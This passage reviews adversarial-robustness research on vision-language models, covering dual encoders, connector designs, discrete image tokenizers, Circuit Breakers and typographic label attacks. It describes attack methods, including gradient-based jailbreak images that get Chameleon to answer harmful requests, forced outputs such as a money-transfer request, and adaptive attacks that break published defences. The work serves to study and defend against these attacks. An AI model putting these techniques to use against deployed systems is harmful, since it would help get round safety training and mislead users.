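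The two pairs may differ because one model relies on DINOv2 more than the other does. On clean TextVQA images, which test reading, DINOv2 alone scores 10.4% and CLIP alone scores 36.7%, but the two together score only 15.1%, so the combined model apparently makes little use of CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP together score 50.5%, close to the 55.1% of SigLIP alone, so that model seems to rely much more on SigLIP. If so, an attack on DINOv2 would do less damage to it. The paper doesn't measure how heavily either model relies on each encoder, so this explanation is a guess.

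Malik and colleagues ran a more realistic version that attacked the combined model and included robust encoders. The table gives scores under a single APGD attack. They fine-tuned all the weights of these language models instead of using LoRA, so the scores differ slightly from the earlier ones for the same encoders.

| Encoders | COCO clean | COCO 2/255 | COCO 8/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 8/255 |
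|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 75.7 | 33.8 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 69.6 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 39.7 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 103.1 | 72.7 | 66.4 | 36.6 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 102.4 | 75.6 | 68.0 | 41.3 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 76.3 | 30.2 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 72.4 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 40.0 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 102.2 | 77.1 | 68.6 | 40.1 |

Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raises clean performance to CLIP's level but removes almost all of the robustness. Even at 2/255, the COCO score falls to 26.3, compared with 102.4 for AdvXL-G alone. Adding FARE instead brings the COCO scores close to FARE's. Malik and colleagues conclude that the weakest encoder limits the model's robustness, which roughly fits every pair they tested.

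Pairing two robust encoders doesn't help much either. Adding AdvXL-H to AdvXL-G raised the attacked COCO score by 1.5 and lowered VQAv2 accuracy by 1.1 points, and both differences are small enough to be chance. An attacker with access to the weights can compute gradients through both encoders at once and perturb the image in whatever way most easily changes the answer, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from one encoder to the other.

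A developer who looks only at clean tests could remove a model's protection without noticing. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are absent from an image, adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised the average F1 score from 82.4 to 86.3, practically the same as with CLIP alone. Neither team reports adversarially training a two-encoder model, which would at least expose the model to cases where one encoder is less reliable than the other.

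### Projection or cross-attention

LLaVA's projection connector puts image vectors in the same sequence as the words of the prompt. A cross-attention connector keeps them out of that sequence, which might limit the harm that damaged vectors do.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, compared one model of each kind. The version of LLaVA-1.5 they tested had a 13-billion-parameter language model and a projection connector. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision had an 8-billion-parameter language model with a cross-attention layer inserted after every fourth layer. They used PGD to attack the images for 500 VQAv2 questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the drop from clean accuracy in brackets.

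| Budget | LLaVA-1.5 (projection) | Llama 3.2 Vision (cross-attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 (7.0) | 36.2 (6.6) |
| 8/255 | 79.0 (8.4) | 33.0 (9.8) |
| 16/255 | 76.8 (10.6) | 36.2 (6.6) |
| 128/255 | 67.4 (20.0) | 37.4 (5.4) |
| 255/255 | 51.4 (36.0) | 31.4 (10.2) |

The last Llama figure comes from a separate run with a clean accuracy of 41.6%. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision was relatively more robust, particularly at large attack budgets, and tentatively attribute this to its connector and larger training set.

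Llama's low starting point undermines this reading. The model got more than half the questions wrong before any attack, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Meta reports 75.2% for it on the full VQAv2 dataset, and Fox and colleagues think their prompt format or image processing probably caused most of the shortfall. As a share of clean accuracy, Llama lost more than LLaVA at 2/255, 8/255 (23% against 10%) and 16/255. LLaVA lost the larger share only at 128/255 and 255/255. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so any remaining accuracy has to come from guessing.

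The attack was also weak, using 5 to 30 steps depending on the budget. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cut the accuracy of a 13B LLaVA on VQAv2 by 42 points at 8/255, five times the drop that Fox and colleagues found. Llama's accuracy rose between 8/255 and 128/255, which can't happen if the attack finds the worst perturbations. A test by Meta, which Fox and colleagues cite, also makes strong resistance unlikely. Meta ran a PGD attack at 8/255 on Llama Guard 3 Vision, a content filter built from Llama 3.2 Vision, and its rate of misclassifying harmful content rose from 21% to 70%.

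Even with a better attack, comparing these two models wouldn't isolate the connector's effect. Llama has a larger image encoder, which Meta kept updating while training the connector, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen. Meta first trained its model on about 6 billion image-text pairs, while LLaVA-1.5's training used about 558,000 pairs and 665,000 instruction examples. The language models also differ.

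Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of connector by placing the same encoders, CLIP and four adversarially trained versions of it, in both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which uses cross-attention. The table gives average scores under attack at 2/255 for CLIP and three of those versions.

| Encoder | LLaVA captions | OpenFlamingo captions | LLaVA questions | OpenFlamingo questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
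| CLIP | 5.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| TeCoA | 26.6 | 23.5 | 26.1 | 16.3 |
| FARE | 39.2 | 31.6 | 29.0 | 19.4 |
| DAFT | 41.5 | 34.0 | 30.1 | 20.3 |

OpenFlamingo, the cross-attention model, had the lower average score with all five encoders, and again at 4/255. Wang and colleagues describe it as less robust overall, but they give no clean scores for it, so the drop caused by the attack is unknown. Schlarmann and Hein measured a clean COCO score of 84.0 for OpenFlamingo, about 30% below LLaVA's 121.6 with ordinary CLIP. Under attack at 2/255 with FARE, OpenFlamingo's COCO score is 47.9, 16% below LLaVA's 56.9. Comparing numbers from two studies is rough, but OpenFlamingo may write worse captions in general without losing a larger share of its score under attack. Its language model and training also differ from LLaVA's.

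The two comparisons favour different connectors, and neither is a fair test. A fair test would train both connectors with the same encoder, language model and data, as NVLM did to compare accuracy, and then attack both with equal effort.

Wang and colleagues' transfer tests give better evidence of how much the connector could matter. They attacked OpenFlamingo with ordinary CLIP at 4/255 and gave the altered images to LLaVA with the same encoder. LLaVA's average caption score fell from 102.4 to 29.6, although its connector and language model played no part in the attack. Question-answering accuracy fell less, from 55.3% to 43.0%. In Malik and colleagues' tests at the same budget, images made to attack a LLaVA with AdvXL-H lowered the COCO score of a LLaVA with CLIP only from 126.5 to 123.1. Changing the encoder therefore blocked nearly all of the damage from a reused attack, but most of the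 damage to captions remained when only the connector and language model changed. A company that builds a model around a publicly available encoder can't rely on a private connector and language model to protect it.

### Models without a separate image encoder

Every model compared above has a separate image encoder, so these results may not apply to a model that feeds image patches almost directly into its language model. This design removes the encoder, through which most of the damage passes. An attacker also can't expect an attack prepared on a public copy of CLIP to work on such a model.

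Removing the vision encoder is unlikely to stop a white-box attack. The model still computes its answer from the pixels through differentiable steps, so an attacker with the weights can still use gradients to search for an adversarial image. Removing the encoder could also make defence harder. A developer can replace LLaVA's encoder with a robust one, but making a model without an encoder robust would probably require adversarial training of the whole network.

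Fox and colleagues propose testing Meta's Llama 4, which reportedly uses early fusion. In early fusion, a model learns from text and images together during pretraining, instead of having images added to a finished language model. An early-fusion model can still have an encoder, so testing Llama 4 would mainly show whether joint training affects robustness. Researchers would need to compare similarly trained models with and without an encoder to measure the effect of removing it.

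## Models that turn images into discrete tokens

In LLaVA, a small shift in an image vector reaches the language model as a small shift. Chameleon and similar models first round each image vector to the nearest entry in a codebook. Developers chose this design mainly for generating images, because a language model can produce the entries' code numbers token by token and a decoder network can turn them into pixels. *UniWeTok* (2026) lists Chameleon and Emu3 among the unified models that use one tokenizer for both understanding and generating images. Rounding might also make a model harder to attack.

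### From a vector to a code number

An image tokenizer starts with an encoder, which turns the image into $T$ vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. It then compares each vector with all $K$ entries $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of the codebook and picks the nearest:

$$q_i = \arg\min_{k} \|h_i - e_k\|_2.$$

The rest of the model receives only the index $q_i$ or its codebook entry, so any other information in the vector $h_i$ is lost. This step is called quantisation.

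Suppose each vector is a single number and the codebook holds 0, 1, 2 and 3. The encoder outputs 1.3 for one patch of an image, so the tokenizer passes the nearest entry, 1, to the language model. If an attacker moves the output to 1.4, the nearest entry is still 1, so rounding removes the error and the language model receives the same input. If the attacker moves it to 1.55, the nearest entry is 2, so rounding enlarges a shift of 0.25 in the encoder's output to a shift of 1 in the language model's input.

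This design may be robust for two reasons. Rounding may remove a small perturbation before the language model receives it, as it removed the shift from 1.3 to 1.4. Rounding also blocks gradients, because the output stays constant until the value crosses 1.5.

### Whether rounding removes small changes

Rounding inputs to the nearest codebook entry works best as a defence when the codebook is small. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) applied this to reinforcement learning agents and found that a smaller codebook left an attacker fewer ways to change the agent's input.

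But a smaller codebook also preserves less detail. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied this trade-off by rounding pixel values in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, two values are enough because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. With the cut-off halfway between them, a black pixel changed by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 still rounds to black. Chen and colleagues could also prove a minimum accuracy under any attack that stays within the allowed pixel change.

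Colour photographs have no such gap between pixel values. Preserving their detail requires many closely spaced codebook entries, so a small change is enough to move a pixel from one entry to the next. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, rounding gave little protection against white-box attacks, even with a codebook fitted to the data.

Image tokenizers must preserve a lot of detail because their decoders have to reconstruct the image. TiTok, which reduces an image to 128 tokens, has a codebook of 8,192 entries, each with 64 numbers. UniTok uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each, which allows $2^{96}$ combinations, and *UniWeTok* proposes a codebook of $2^{128}$ entries.

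Tokenizers also round at a less favourable point than defences that round pixels. In those defences, the perturbation budget directly limits how far each value can move before rounding. A tokenizer rounds the output of a deep network, and the budget does not directly limit how far a change of 4/255 in the pixels can move that output.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues, in their 2026 work on tokenizers, built an attack around this weakness. It searches for the perturbation that moves the vectors as far as possible before the rounding:

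$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\|_2^2.$$

The attacker needs neither the codebook nor any knowledge of the user's question.

They ran this attack on TiTok with 500 ImageNet photographs, counted the tokens that changed, and checked whether the attack had fooled FuseLIP, a model built on TiTok. At 4/255, successful attacks changed about 127 of the 128 tokens. Failed attacks changed 125 or 126, depending on the model's size, so rounding left only two or three tokens unchanged. Rounding worked best at 2/255 with the smaller model, where failed attacks changed 77 tokens on average, compared with 118 for the larger model.

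A model can still give the right answer when nearly all its image tokens have changed, probably because many of the new codes lie close to the old ones in the codebook and carry similar information. If so, the tolerance comes from the part of the model that interprets the tokens, and rounding contributes little. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to move the vectors a long way and can't rely on changing the indices alone.

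Stronger attacks, computed through the whole model, remove most or all of its accuracy. UniTok can classify images without further training, as CLIP does, and scores 67.3% on clean ImageNet images. At 2/255 its accuracy falls to zero, as ordinary CLIP's does. UniTok-MLLM, a chat model that combines UniTok with a 7-billion-parameter language model, answers 66.9% of questions correctly on average across three question sets. Its average falls to 10.0% at 2/255 and 6.4% at 4/255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues didn't test the same models with the rounding removed, so rounding may still give a small benefit, but the scores at 4/255 are too low for that benefit to be useful.

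### Adversarial training of the tokenizer

To make the tokenizers robust, Bhagwatkar and colleagues adapted FARE's objective, applying it to every vector that the tokenizer will round instead of one vector for the whole image. With $\theta$ for the weights of the encoder in training and $\theta_0$ for those of the original, training solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \|h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta) - h_i^{\theta_0}(x)\|_2^2.$$

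The codebook stays frozen, so each code number keeps its meaning and the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. In principle, rounding should help, because the new vector only has to fall in the same region as the old one to give the same token.

Training took one pass over ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for different training budgets, on clean images and under attacks at 4/255 computed through the whole model. FuseLIP (Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues, 2025) feeds image tokens and word tokens into one network and produces a single vector for both. Its average covers two classification tests and two retrieval tests, in which the model has to find the crop that matches a given picture and description. The UniTok column covers three classification tests.

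| Training budget | FuseLIP, clean | FuseLIP, attacked | UniTok, clean | UniTok, attacked | UniTok-MLLM, clean | UniTok-MLLM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 77.3 | 0.6 | 84.1 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 6.4 |
| 4/255 | 74.6 | 27.0 | 82.4 | 36.0 | 62.5 | 35.2 |
| 8/255 | 72.2 | 38.3 | 77.8 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 39.4 |
| 12/255 | 68.1 | 40.0 | 72.8 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| 16/255 | 63.5 | 40.6 | 66.7 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 38.6 |

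Only the encoder's training changes within each column, so these results isolate the effect of adversarial training on models that all use rounding. With a tokenizer trained at 8/255, UniTok-MLLM keeps two-thirds of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with a tenth for the standard version, but its clean accuracy is 7.8 points lower. Training at 12/255 or 16/255 lowers clean scores further and raises scores under attack by at most another 2.3 points.

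Training at twice the test budget worked better than training at the test budget, probably because the training attack is weaker than the test attack. The training attack only pushes vectors away from their original positions, while the test attack searches for changes that make the answer wrong.

The weakness of the training attack also explains why, after training at 8/255 or more, the embedding attack no longer changed any TiTok tokens at 2/255 or 4/255. Bhagwatkar and colleagues take this as a sign of stable encoding, and it looks like evidence for rounding. But an attack through the whole model at 2/255 still cut accuracy from 89.6% to 69.0% on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. FuseLIP receives an image only as tokens, so this attack must have found harmful token changes that the embedding attack missed.

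The results of the two attacks differ just as much on question answering. With the tokenizer trained at 8/255, UniTok-MLLM averages 59.1% under the embedding attack at 4/255, the same as its clean score, and 39.4% under the attack on the whole model. The embedding attack takes little compute and works well for training, but a developer who also used it for testing would see no drop in the model's score.

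In tests where the attacker chose the target caption, an attack on UniTok alone made the standard model describe a photograph of a train as a panda in a zoo enclosure. With the robust tokenizer, the model still described a train. When the attacker used the whole model to force a specific sentence, such as a request to transfer money, the standard version produced it and the robust one didn't. These are individual examples at 4/255 with no reported success rate, so how often the defence would fail can't be determined from them.

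### Cost and reuse

Training only the tokenizer's encoder is faster than training the full model. For the smaller FuseLIP, one training step took 1.17 seconds per sample when it updated only the encoder (25.8 million parameters) and 2.56 seconds when it updated the full model (68 million). The difference should be greater for a chat model such as UniTok-MLLM, where the language model is far larger than the tokenizer.

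A robust tokenizer is also easier to reuse if its training wasn't tied to one task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues adversarially trained TiTok together with an Imagenette classifier, using the correct labels. On Imagenette, it scored 90.6% on clean images and 79.4% under attack at 2/255, compared with 84.2% and 64.4% for label-free training. When they put the same tokenizer into FuseLIP, clean accuracy on the two retrieval tests was 31.8% and 15.2%, while label-free training gave about 60% on both. The published comparison mixes two sizes of FuseLIP, but the gap is too large for the size difference to explain.

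They attribute the poor transfer to overfitting, but there may also be a simpler cause. The task-specific training updated the codebook without requiring images to keep the code numbers that FuseLIP had been trained on. Testing a version with a frozen codebook would show how much of the loss comes from narrow training and how much from the changed code numbers.

More varied training images made little difference. The paper reports slightly better results from CC3M, a captioned web collection almost three times the size of ImageNet, but that comparison combines models of different sizes. For the larger FuseLIP, training at 8/255 on CC3M gave average scores of 70.3% on clean images and 37.8% under attack at 4/255, compared with 72.2% and 38.3% for ImageNet. CC3M is also far smaller than the web-scale collections used to train the most robust CLIP-style encoders, and this work did not include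 a tokenizer trained on attacked images from the start.

### Whether blocked gradients stop an attacker

The idea of protecting a model by making its input discrete is older than multimodal models. Thermometer encoding replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale became 1111110000. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% under attack with perturbations of about 8/255, without adversarial training.

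*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes how to get around such a step. The attacker runs the model normally, with the discrete step in place, but computes the gradient as if that step were a smooth function. In the one-dimensional example, the attacker would treat the output as rising with the input. The gradient then points upward, and a few steps from 1.3 are enough to cross 1.5 and change the token. This attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding from 50% to zero.

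By blocking gradients, the discrete step also weakened the attacks used in adversarial training, so a thermometer-encoded model trained on them learned to resist only weak attacks. The model appeared to reach 80% accuracy, but the better attack lowered it to 30%, well below the 47% of an adversarially trained model without the encoding.

Even with an approximate gradient, rounding can hide an attack's progress. APGD keeps the most damaging image found so far, but movement within one codebook region doesn't change a loss measured after rounding. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' embedding attack left the larger FuseLIP with 49.0% accuracy on Imagenette at 4/255 when they measured the loss after rounding, and 37.6% when they measured it before rounding with the same gradients. A badly designed attack can therefore make a model with discrete tokens look more robust than it is.

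Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested blocked gradients as a defence in the 7-billion-parameter version of Chameleon. They trained a small network to approximate the rounding step smoothly, then used gradients through this network to alter images and try to make Chameleon answer 80 harmful requests. Without an attack, Chameleon refused 77.5% of these requests. They prepared a separate image for each request and tried two versions of the network, one that predicts code numbers and one that predicts the vectors the language model uses for them.

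| Stand-in predicts | Success with stand-in in place | Success through the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Code numbers | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| Language-model vectors | 70.0% | 0.0% |

Without an attack, 2.5% of the requests produced a harmful answer. An approximate gradient was enough to defeat the blocking, even though one of the two versions failed completely with the real tokenizer.

The right-hand column matters more in practice, because a deployed copy of Chameleon rounds every image it receives. Success through the stand-in shows only that the attack works on a modified model. The vector version probably failed because its images relied on vectors that match no codebook entry, which the real tokenizer replaces. Both figures may also understate the risk, because the search used the stand-in for the model's output as well as for the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of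 Security* found that doing this makes an attack much weaker or useless.

Rando and colleagues put no limit on how much they altered the images, so these results don't show whether rounding absorbs small changes. An attacker without a limit can push any vector far past the edge of its region. The tests on UniTok and TiTok are the relevant evidence because they allow only small changes.

Rando and colleagues also compared images with an automated search over words, which succeeded on 63.8% of the requests and took about three times as much computation. Their conclusion that images outperform text holds only with the stand-in in place, since the best image result through the real tokenizer is 47.5%. But the image attack's lower computation still indicates that turning images into tokens doesn't make them as hard to search as text, because an attacker can still adjust the pixels in tiny steps.

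None of the attack images worked on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon. Images designed to change one language model's answers may fail on another, but attacks that target only the tokenizer, like those on UniTok, don't depend on the language model in the same way.

### Circuit Breakers

If hostile images get through the tokenizer, a defender can still try to stop the harmful answer inside the language model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a training method that disrupts the internal states a model goes through when it writes harmful text. Their reasoning is that attacks vary endlessly but must all produce the same kind of output. The method isn't adversarial training, because it doesn't train on attacked inputs, and it doesn't change the architecture.

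The method starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. It also needs two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and refusals that the model should keep producing. Let $r_0$ be the internal vectors of the frozen copy and $r$ those of the copy in training. For a harmful text $x_s$ and an ordinary text $x_r$, the two losses are

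$$L_s = \max\big(0,\; \cos(r(x_s), r_0(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \|r(x_r) - r_0(x_r)\|_2.$$

The copies are identical at first, so the cosine on harmful text is 1. Training lowers it towards 0, where the new vectors are at right angles to the old ones and no longer carry the content needed to continue the harmful answer. The other loss keeps the vectors for ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on $L_s$ and ends with equal weight on both losses. When someone attacks the finished model, it tends to break off its answer and refuse or produce nonsense.

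On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the average attack success rate across ten text-based tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. Zou and colleagues also applied the method to a LLaVA model and attacked it with images altered by up to 32/255 per pixel over 1,000 steps. The model complied with 84% fewer harmful requests than the original. Its training data included multimodal examples, so this test doesn't show whether training on text alone would have been enough. Zou and colleagues point out that the method doesn't protect against attacks that only make the model misidentify an object, because a wrong label isn't harmful text.

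Rando and colleagues trained Chameleon with Circuit Breakers on text alone, then made new attack images against the protected model. The attack success rate fell from 71.3% to 0% with one stand-in and from 70.0% to 3.8% with the other. Images designed to work across many requests succeeded up to 10% of the time. Protection learned from text evidently carried over to images, which fits the idea of targeting the harmful output rather than the inputs that lead to it.

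However, the protected Chameleon often produced gibberish, and Rando and colleagues call such models frequently unusable. They did not count answers with more than 15 special characters as successful attacks, because the automatic judge sometimes mistook them for harmful ones. They report no scores on ordinary tasks, so it is unclear how useful the protected model remained. The attack was also not fully adaptive, because its goal was still to get the model to begin a compliant answer and it did nothing to counter the disrupted internal states.

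Later tests on text found the defence much weaker than first reported. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated one of the original tests, in which the attacker alters the language model's input vectors directly instead of choosing words. Zou and colleagues had reported attack success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% on two protected models. Schwinn and Geisler made a few changes to the search, sampled several answers per request, and reached 100% on both.

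This attack requires control of the model's internals. Schwinn and Geisler note that this is unrealistic against a closed model and that other models are also vulnerable to the attack. Someone who can only send images to Chameleon couldn't carry it out, because the real tokenizer outputs only codebook entries. LLaVA isn't limited to a codebook, but an attacker who sends it images can still reach only the vectors that its encoder can produce from an image.

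Two other tests used ordinary text. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested conversations that approach a harmful request over several turns, and 54.2% of the automated attempts succeeded against the protected Llama 3. Attempts succeeded only slightly more often against the unprotected model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported 100% success against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had also used. The attacker was a language model that learned from its failed attempts.

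Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In their view, the only training that has produced meaningful robustness is adversarial training that optimises attacks inside the training loop, and it works only against the kind of attack used there. Unlike Circuit Breakers, training a tokenizer on embedding attacks is adversarial training of this kind.

None of these later tests attacked Circuit Breakers through images, so the low success rates on Chameleon have not been tested against a fully adaptive image attack. This may matter little for jailbreaks, because a user who wants a harmful answer can usually type as well as upload a picture.

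## Writing inside images

Sticking a label that reads "pear" on an apple is a simple typographic attack. A classifier built on CLIP may answer "pear" even though the apple is in plain view.

Adversarial training on pixels doesn't prepare a model for writing inside an image, because writing changes colour values far more than a budget such as 8/255 allows. Raising the budget enough to allow it wouldn't work, because at 128/255 an attacker can already turn any photograph a uniform grey.

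A second difficulty is that the model is supposed to read text in images. Shown an apple labelled "pear", it should answer "apple" when asked what the fruit is and "pear" when asked what the label says. The correct answer depends on the question, which LLaVA's image encoder never receives.

Text added to an image lowers a model's accuracy mostly through its meaning. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) altered the added text in 600 attacked images and tested two recent models. Average accuracy was 88.9% on the clean images and 57.1% under attack. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font or contrast, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text, scrambling it or substituting a neutral word raised it to 86.6%.

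Newer models are no safer than older ones. *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe et al., 2025) introduced RIO-Bench, which adds the name of an absent object to a photograph and asks which of four objects, including the one named, is present. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 73.7% for LLaVA-1.5, from 96.1% to 72.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 95.5% to 59.2% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's cross-attention connector evidently doesn't stop the attack, but the models differ in too many ways to tell whether the connector makes Llama more or less vulnerable.

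### Whether robust encoders resist labels

FARE, TeCoA and the web-scale robust encoders appear to have no published scores against misleading labels. Wang and colleagues' tests of ΔCLIP and the models built on it covered classification, retrieval, captioning, question answering and hallucination across more than 20 datasets, but none used misleading labels.

FARE's training objective gives little reason to expect resistance to misleading writing in images, because it keeps the new encoder close to CLIP. If the training set contained a photo of an apple with a label reading "pear", the new encoder would be trained to match CLIP's own vector for that photo, including any error the label had caused.

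Some robust encoders read text in images poorly. In Wang and colleagues' tests on clean TextVQA images, LLaVA scored 46.1% with ordinary CLIP, 27.1% with FARE and 20.4% with TeCoA. FARE and TeCoA might therefore resist some misleading labels only because they can't read them, though they may still read large print. ΔCLIP reads almost as well as ordinary CLIP and is probably about as easy to mislead. Researchers could check this easily by running existing typographic datasets through the released encoders.

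### Dyslexify

Other defenders have looked for the parts of CLIP that carry information about written words and switched them off. Each layer of the image encoder contains several attention heads. A head gives every image patch a weight and passes on a weighted mix of the patches' contents. One position that receives this mix is the class token, an extra token that CLIP uses to produce its vector for the whole image.

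Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first trained simple classifiers on the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word more than 99% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head $h$ a score:

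$$T_h = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}.$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that the head gives to patch $t$ of image $x$ when it updates the class token. If the weights add up to 0.8 over all patches and 0.6 over the text, that image contributes 0.75 to the score.

They then switch off heads one at a time, starting with the highest score, by setting the head's contribution to the class token to zero. A head stays off if this improves accuracy on mislabelled ImageNet pictures. The procedure stops before accuracy on clean pictures falls by one percentage point, or once ten heads in a row have not improved accuracy on the mislabelled pictures. It removes 8 of 144 heads from the smallest model and 29 of 288 from a ViT-L.

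On that ViT-L, accuracy on a mislabelled 100-class version of ImageNet rose from 51.9% to 72.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.5%. The largest clean loss on any object dataset was 1.7 points. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, the method raised accuracy under attack from 62.1% to 81.4% on one melanoma dataset without lowering the clean score. Each comparison uses the same network before and after the edit, so the edit alone explains the change.

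The clean scores don't reflect a large loss of reading ability, because recognising objects rarely requires reading. On a test of reading single words, the ViT-L's score fell from 65.8% to 35.5%, and the five models lost between 8 and 30 points depending on their size and the list of possible words. Hufe and colleagues recommend these models only where the risk from hostile text outweighs the value of reading.

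In the team's tests, a much simpler defence, which used text-detection software to find the words and blur them, gave higher accuracy on the mislabelled images than Dyslexify at all five model sizes (75.1% against 72.2% for the ViT-L). It barely changed accuracy on clean images. However, blurring has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no work once the heads are switched off.

Dyslexify also doesn't protect the output that many chat models use. It stops selected attention heads from writing to the class token but leaves the patch vectors unchanged, and LLaVA builds its visual tokens from those vectors. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the benefit. They didn't test an adaptive attack because, they argue, typographic attacks can't be optimised with gradients. An attacker could still try many words, sizes and positions and keep whichever works.

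### Concept localisation

Dyslexify's score measures where a head attends, but not what information it takes from there. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures both. It treats a concept, such as the presence of lettering, as a direction in the space of a head's output vectors. Learning the meaningful directions would take a lot of data and compute, so the method samples many random directions and relies on some of them lying close to a text-related concept.

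For a direction $u$, let $V_j(u)$ be how strongly the content of patch $j$ points that way, and $F(u)$ the average over all positions, weighted by the head's attention. The effect of paying slightly more attention to patch $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,\big(V_j(u) - F(u)\big),$$

where $s_j$ is the attention score before the head converts its scores into the weights $A_j$. A positive value means that the patch supports the concept more than average. Liu and colleagues average the positive values over patches with text, giving $M^+$, and over patches without text, giving $M^-$. The head's score is the mean of $M^+/(M^+ + M^-)$ over the sampled directions and images. A score near 1 marks a head that draws mainly on writing.

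They examine only the last fifth of the layers and by default select attention heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average. This takes 1,280 images with added text and less than a minute on one GPU. In CLIP, they then make the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads, so those heads pass it no information from the image patches.

The table averages accuracy over five sizes of CLIP. The first three columns show accuracy on typographic attacks, many of them photographs of objects with handwritten notes. *Defense-Prefix*, introduced in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), leaves the encoder unchanged and learns an extra token to place before each class name.

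| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 81.0 |
| Concept localisation | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 81.0 |

Liu and colleagues report an average lead of 6.1 points over Dyslexify, but their comparison includes a fourth dataset and restricts Dyslexify to the same small sample of images. The lead over Dyslexify's originally published results, shown here, is 4.6 points. The RTA-100 column is the most reliable because that set has 1,000 images, while the Disentangling and PAINT sets have fewer than 200 each.

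The method carries over only weakly to large multimodal models. Many of these have no class token, so Liu and colleagues score heads using the first visual token, from the top-left corner of the image, and set the selected heads' whole output to zero. Across seven models on RIO-Bench, accuracy under attack rose by 0.0 to 1.7 points. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 70.1% to 71.7%, compared with about 96% when there is no misleading word. The edit changed accuracy on clean images by −0.3 to +0.6 points. Liu and colleagues call the gains substantial, but the edit recovers very little of the accuracy lost to the attack.

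*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) is a follow-up that tries to lose less accuracy on ordinary images. It records how large each selected head's output normally is on pictures without text, and suppresses the head only when its output is unusually large. Liu, Ye and colleagues report almost no loss of clean accuracy on CLIP models. This should help with pictures that contain no writing, but a genuine road sign may also trigger the suppression. Hufe and colleagues found that one text-reading head also became active on ordinary photographs with watermarks or copyright tags.

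### Reading some words and ignoring others

RIO-Bench measures the conflict directly by pairing each photograph with two questions, one about an object and one about text that is really in the scene. Models answer both questions with and without a misleading word added elsewhere in the picture. Waseda and colleagues used it to compare two ways of fine-tuning on 16,000 attacked examples. One used only object questions, for which the added word is always misleading. The other used equal numbers of object and reading questions.

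This is close to adversarial training because the models learn from attacked inputs, but the team prepared the attacks in advance instead of searching for new ones against the current model. The scores are percentages, averaged over attack difficulty levels.

| Model and training | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Reading, clean | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 93.5 | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
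| Trained on object questions | 97.6 | 98.1 | 30.3 | 22.6 |
| Trained on both | 97.4 | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
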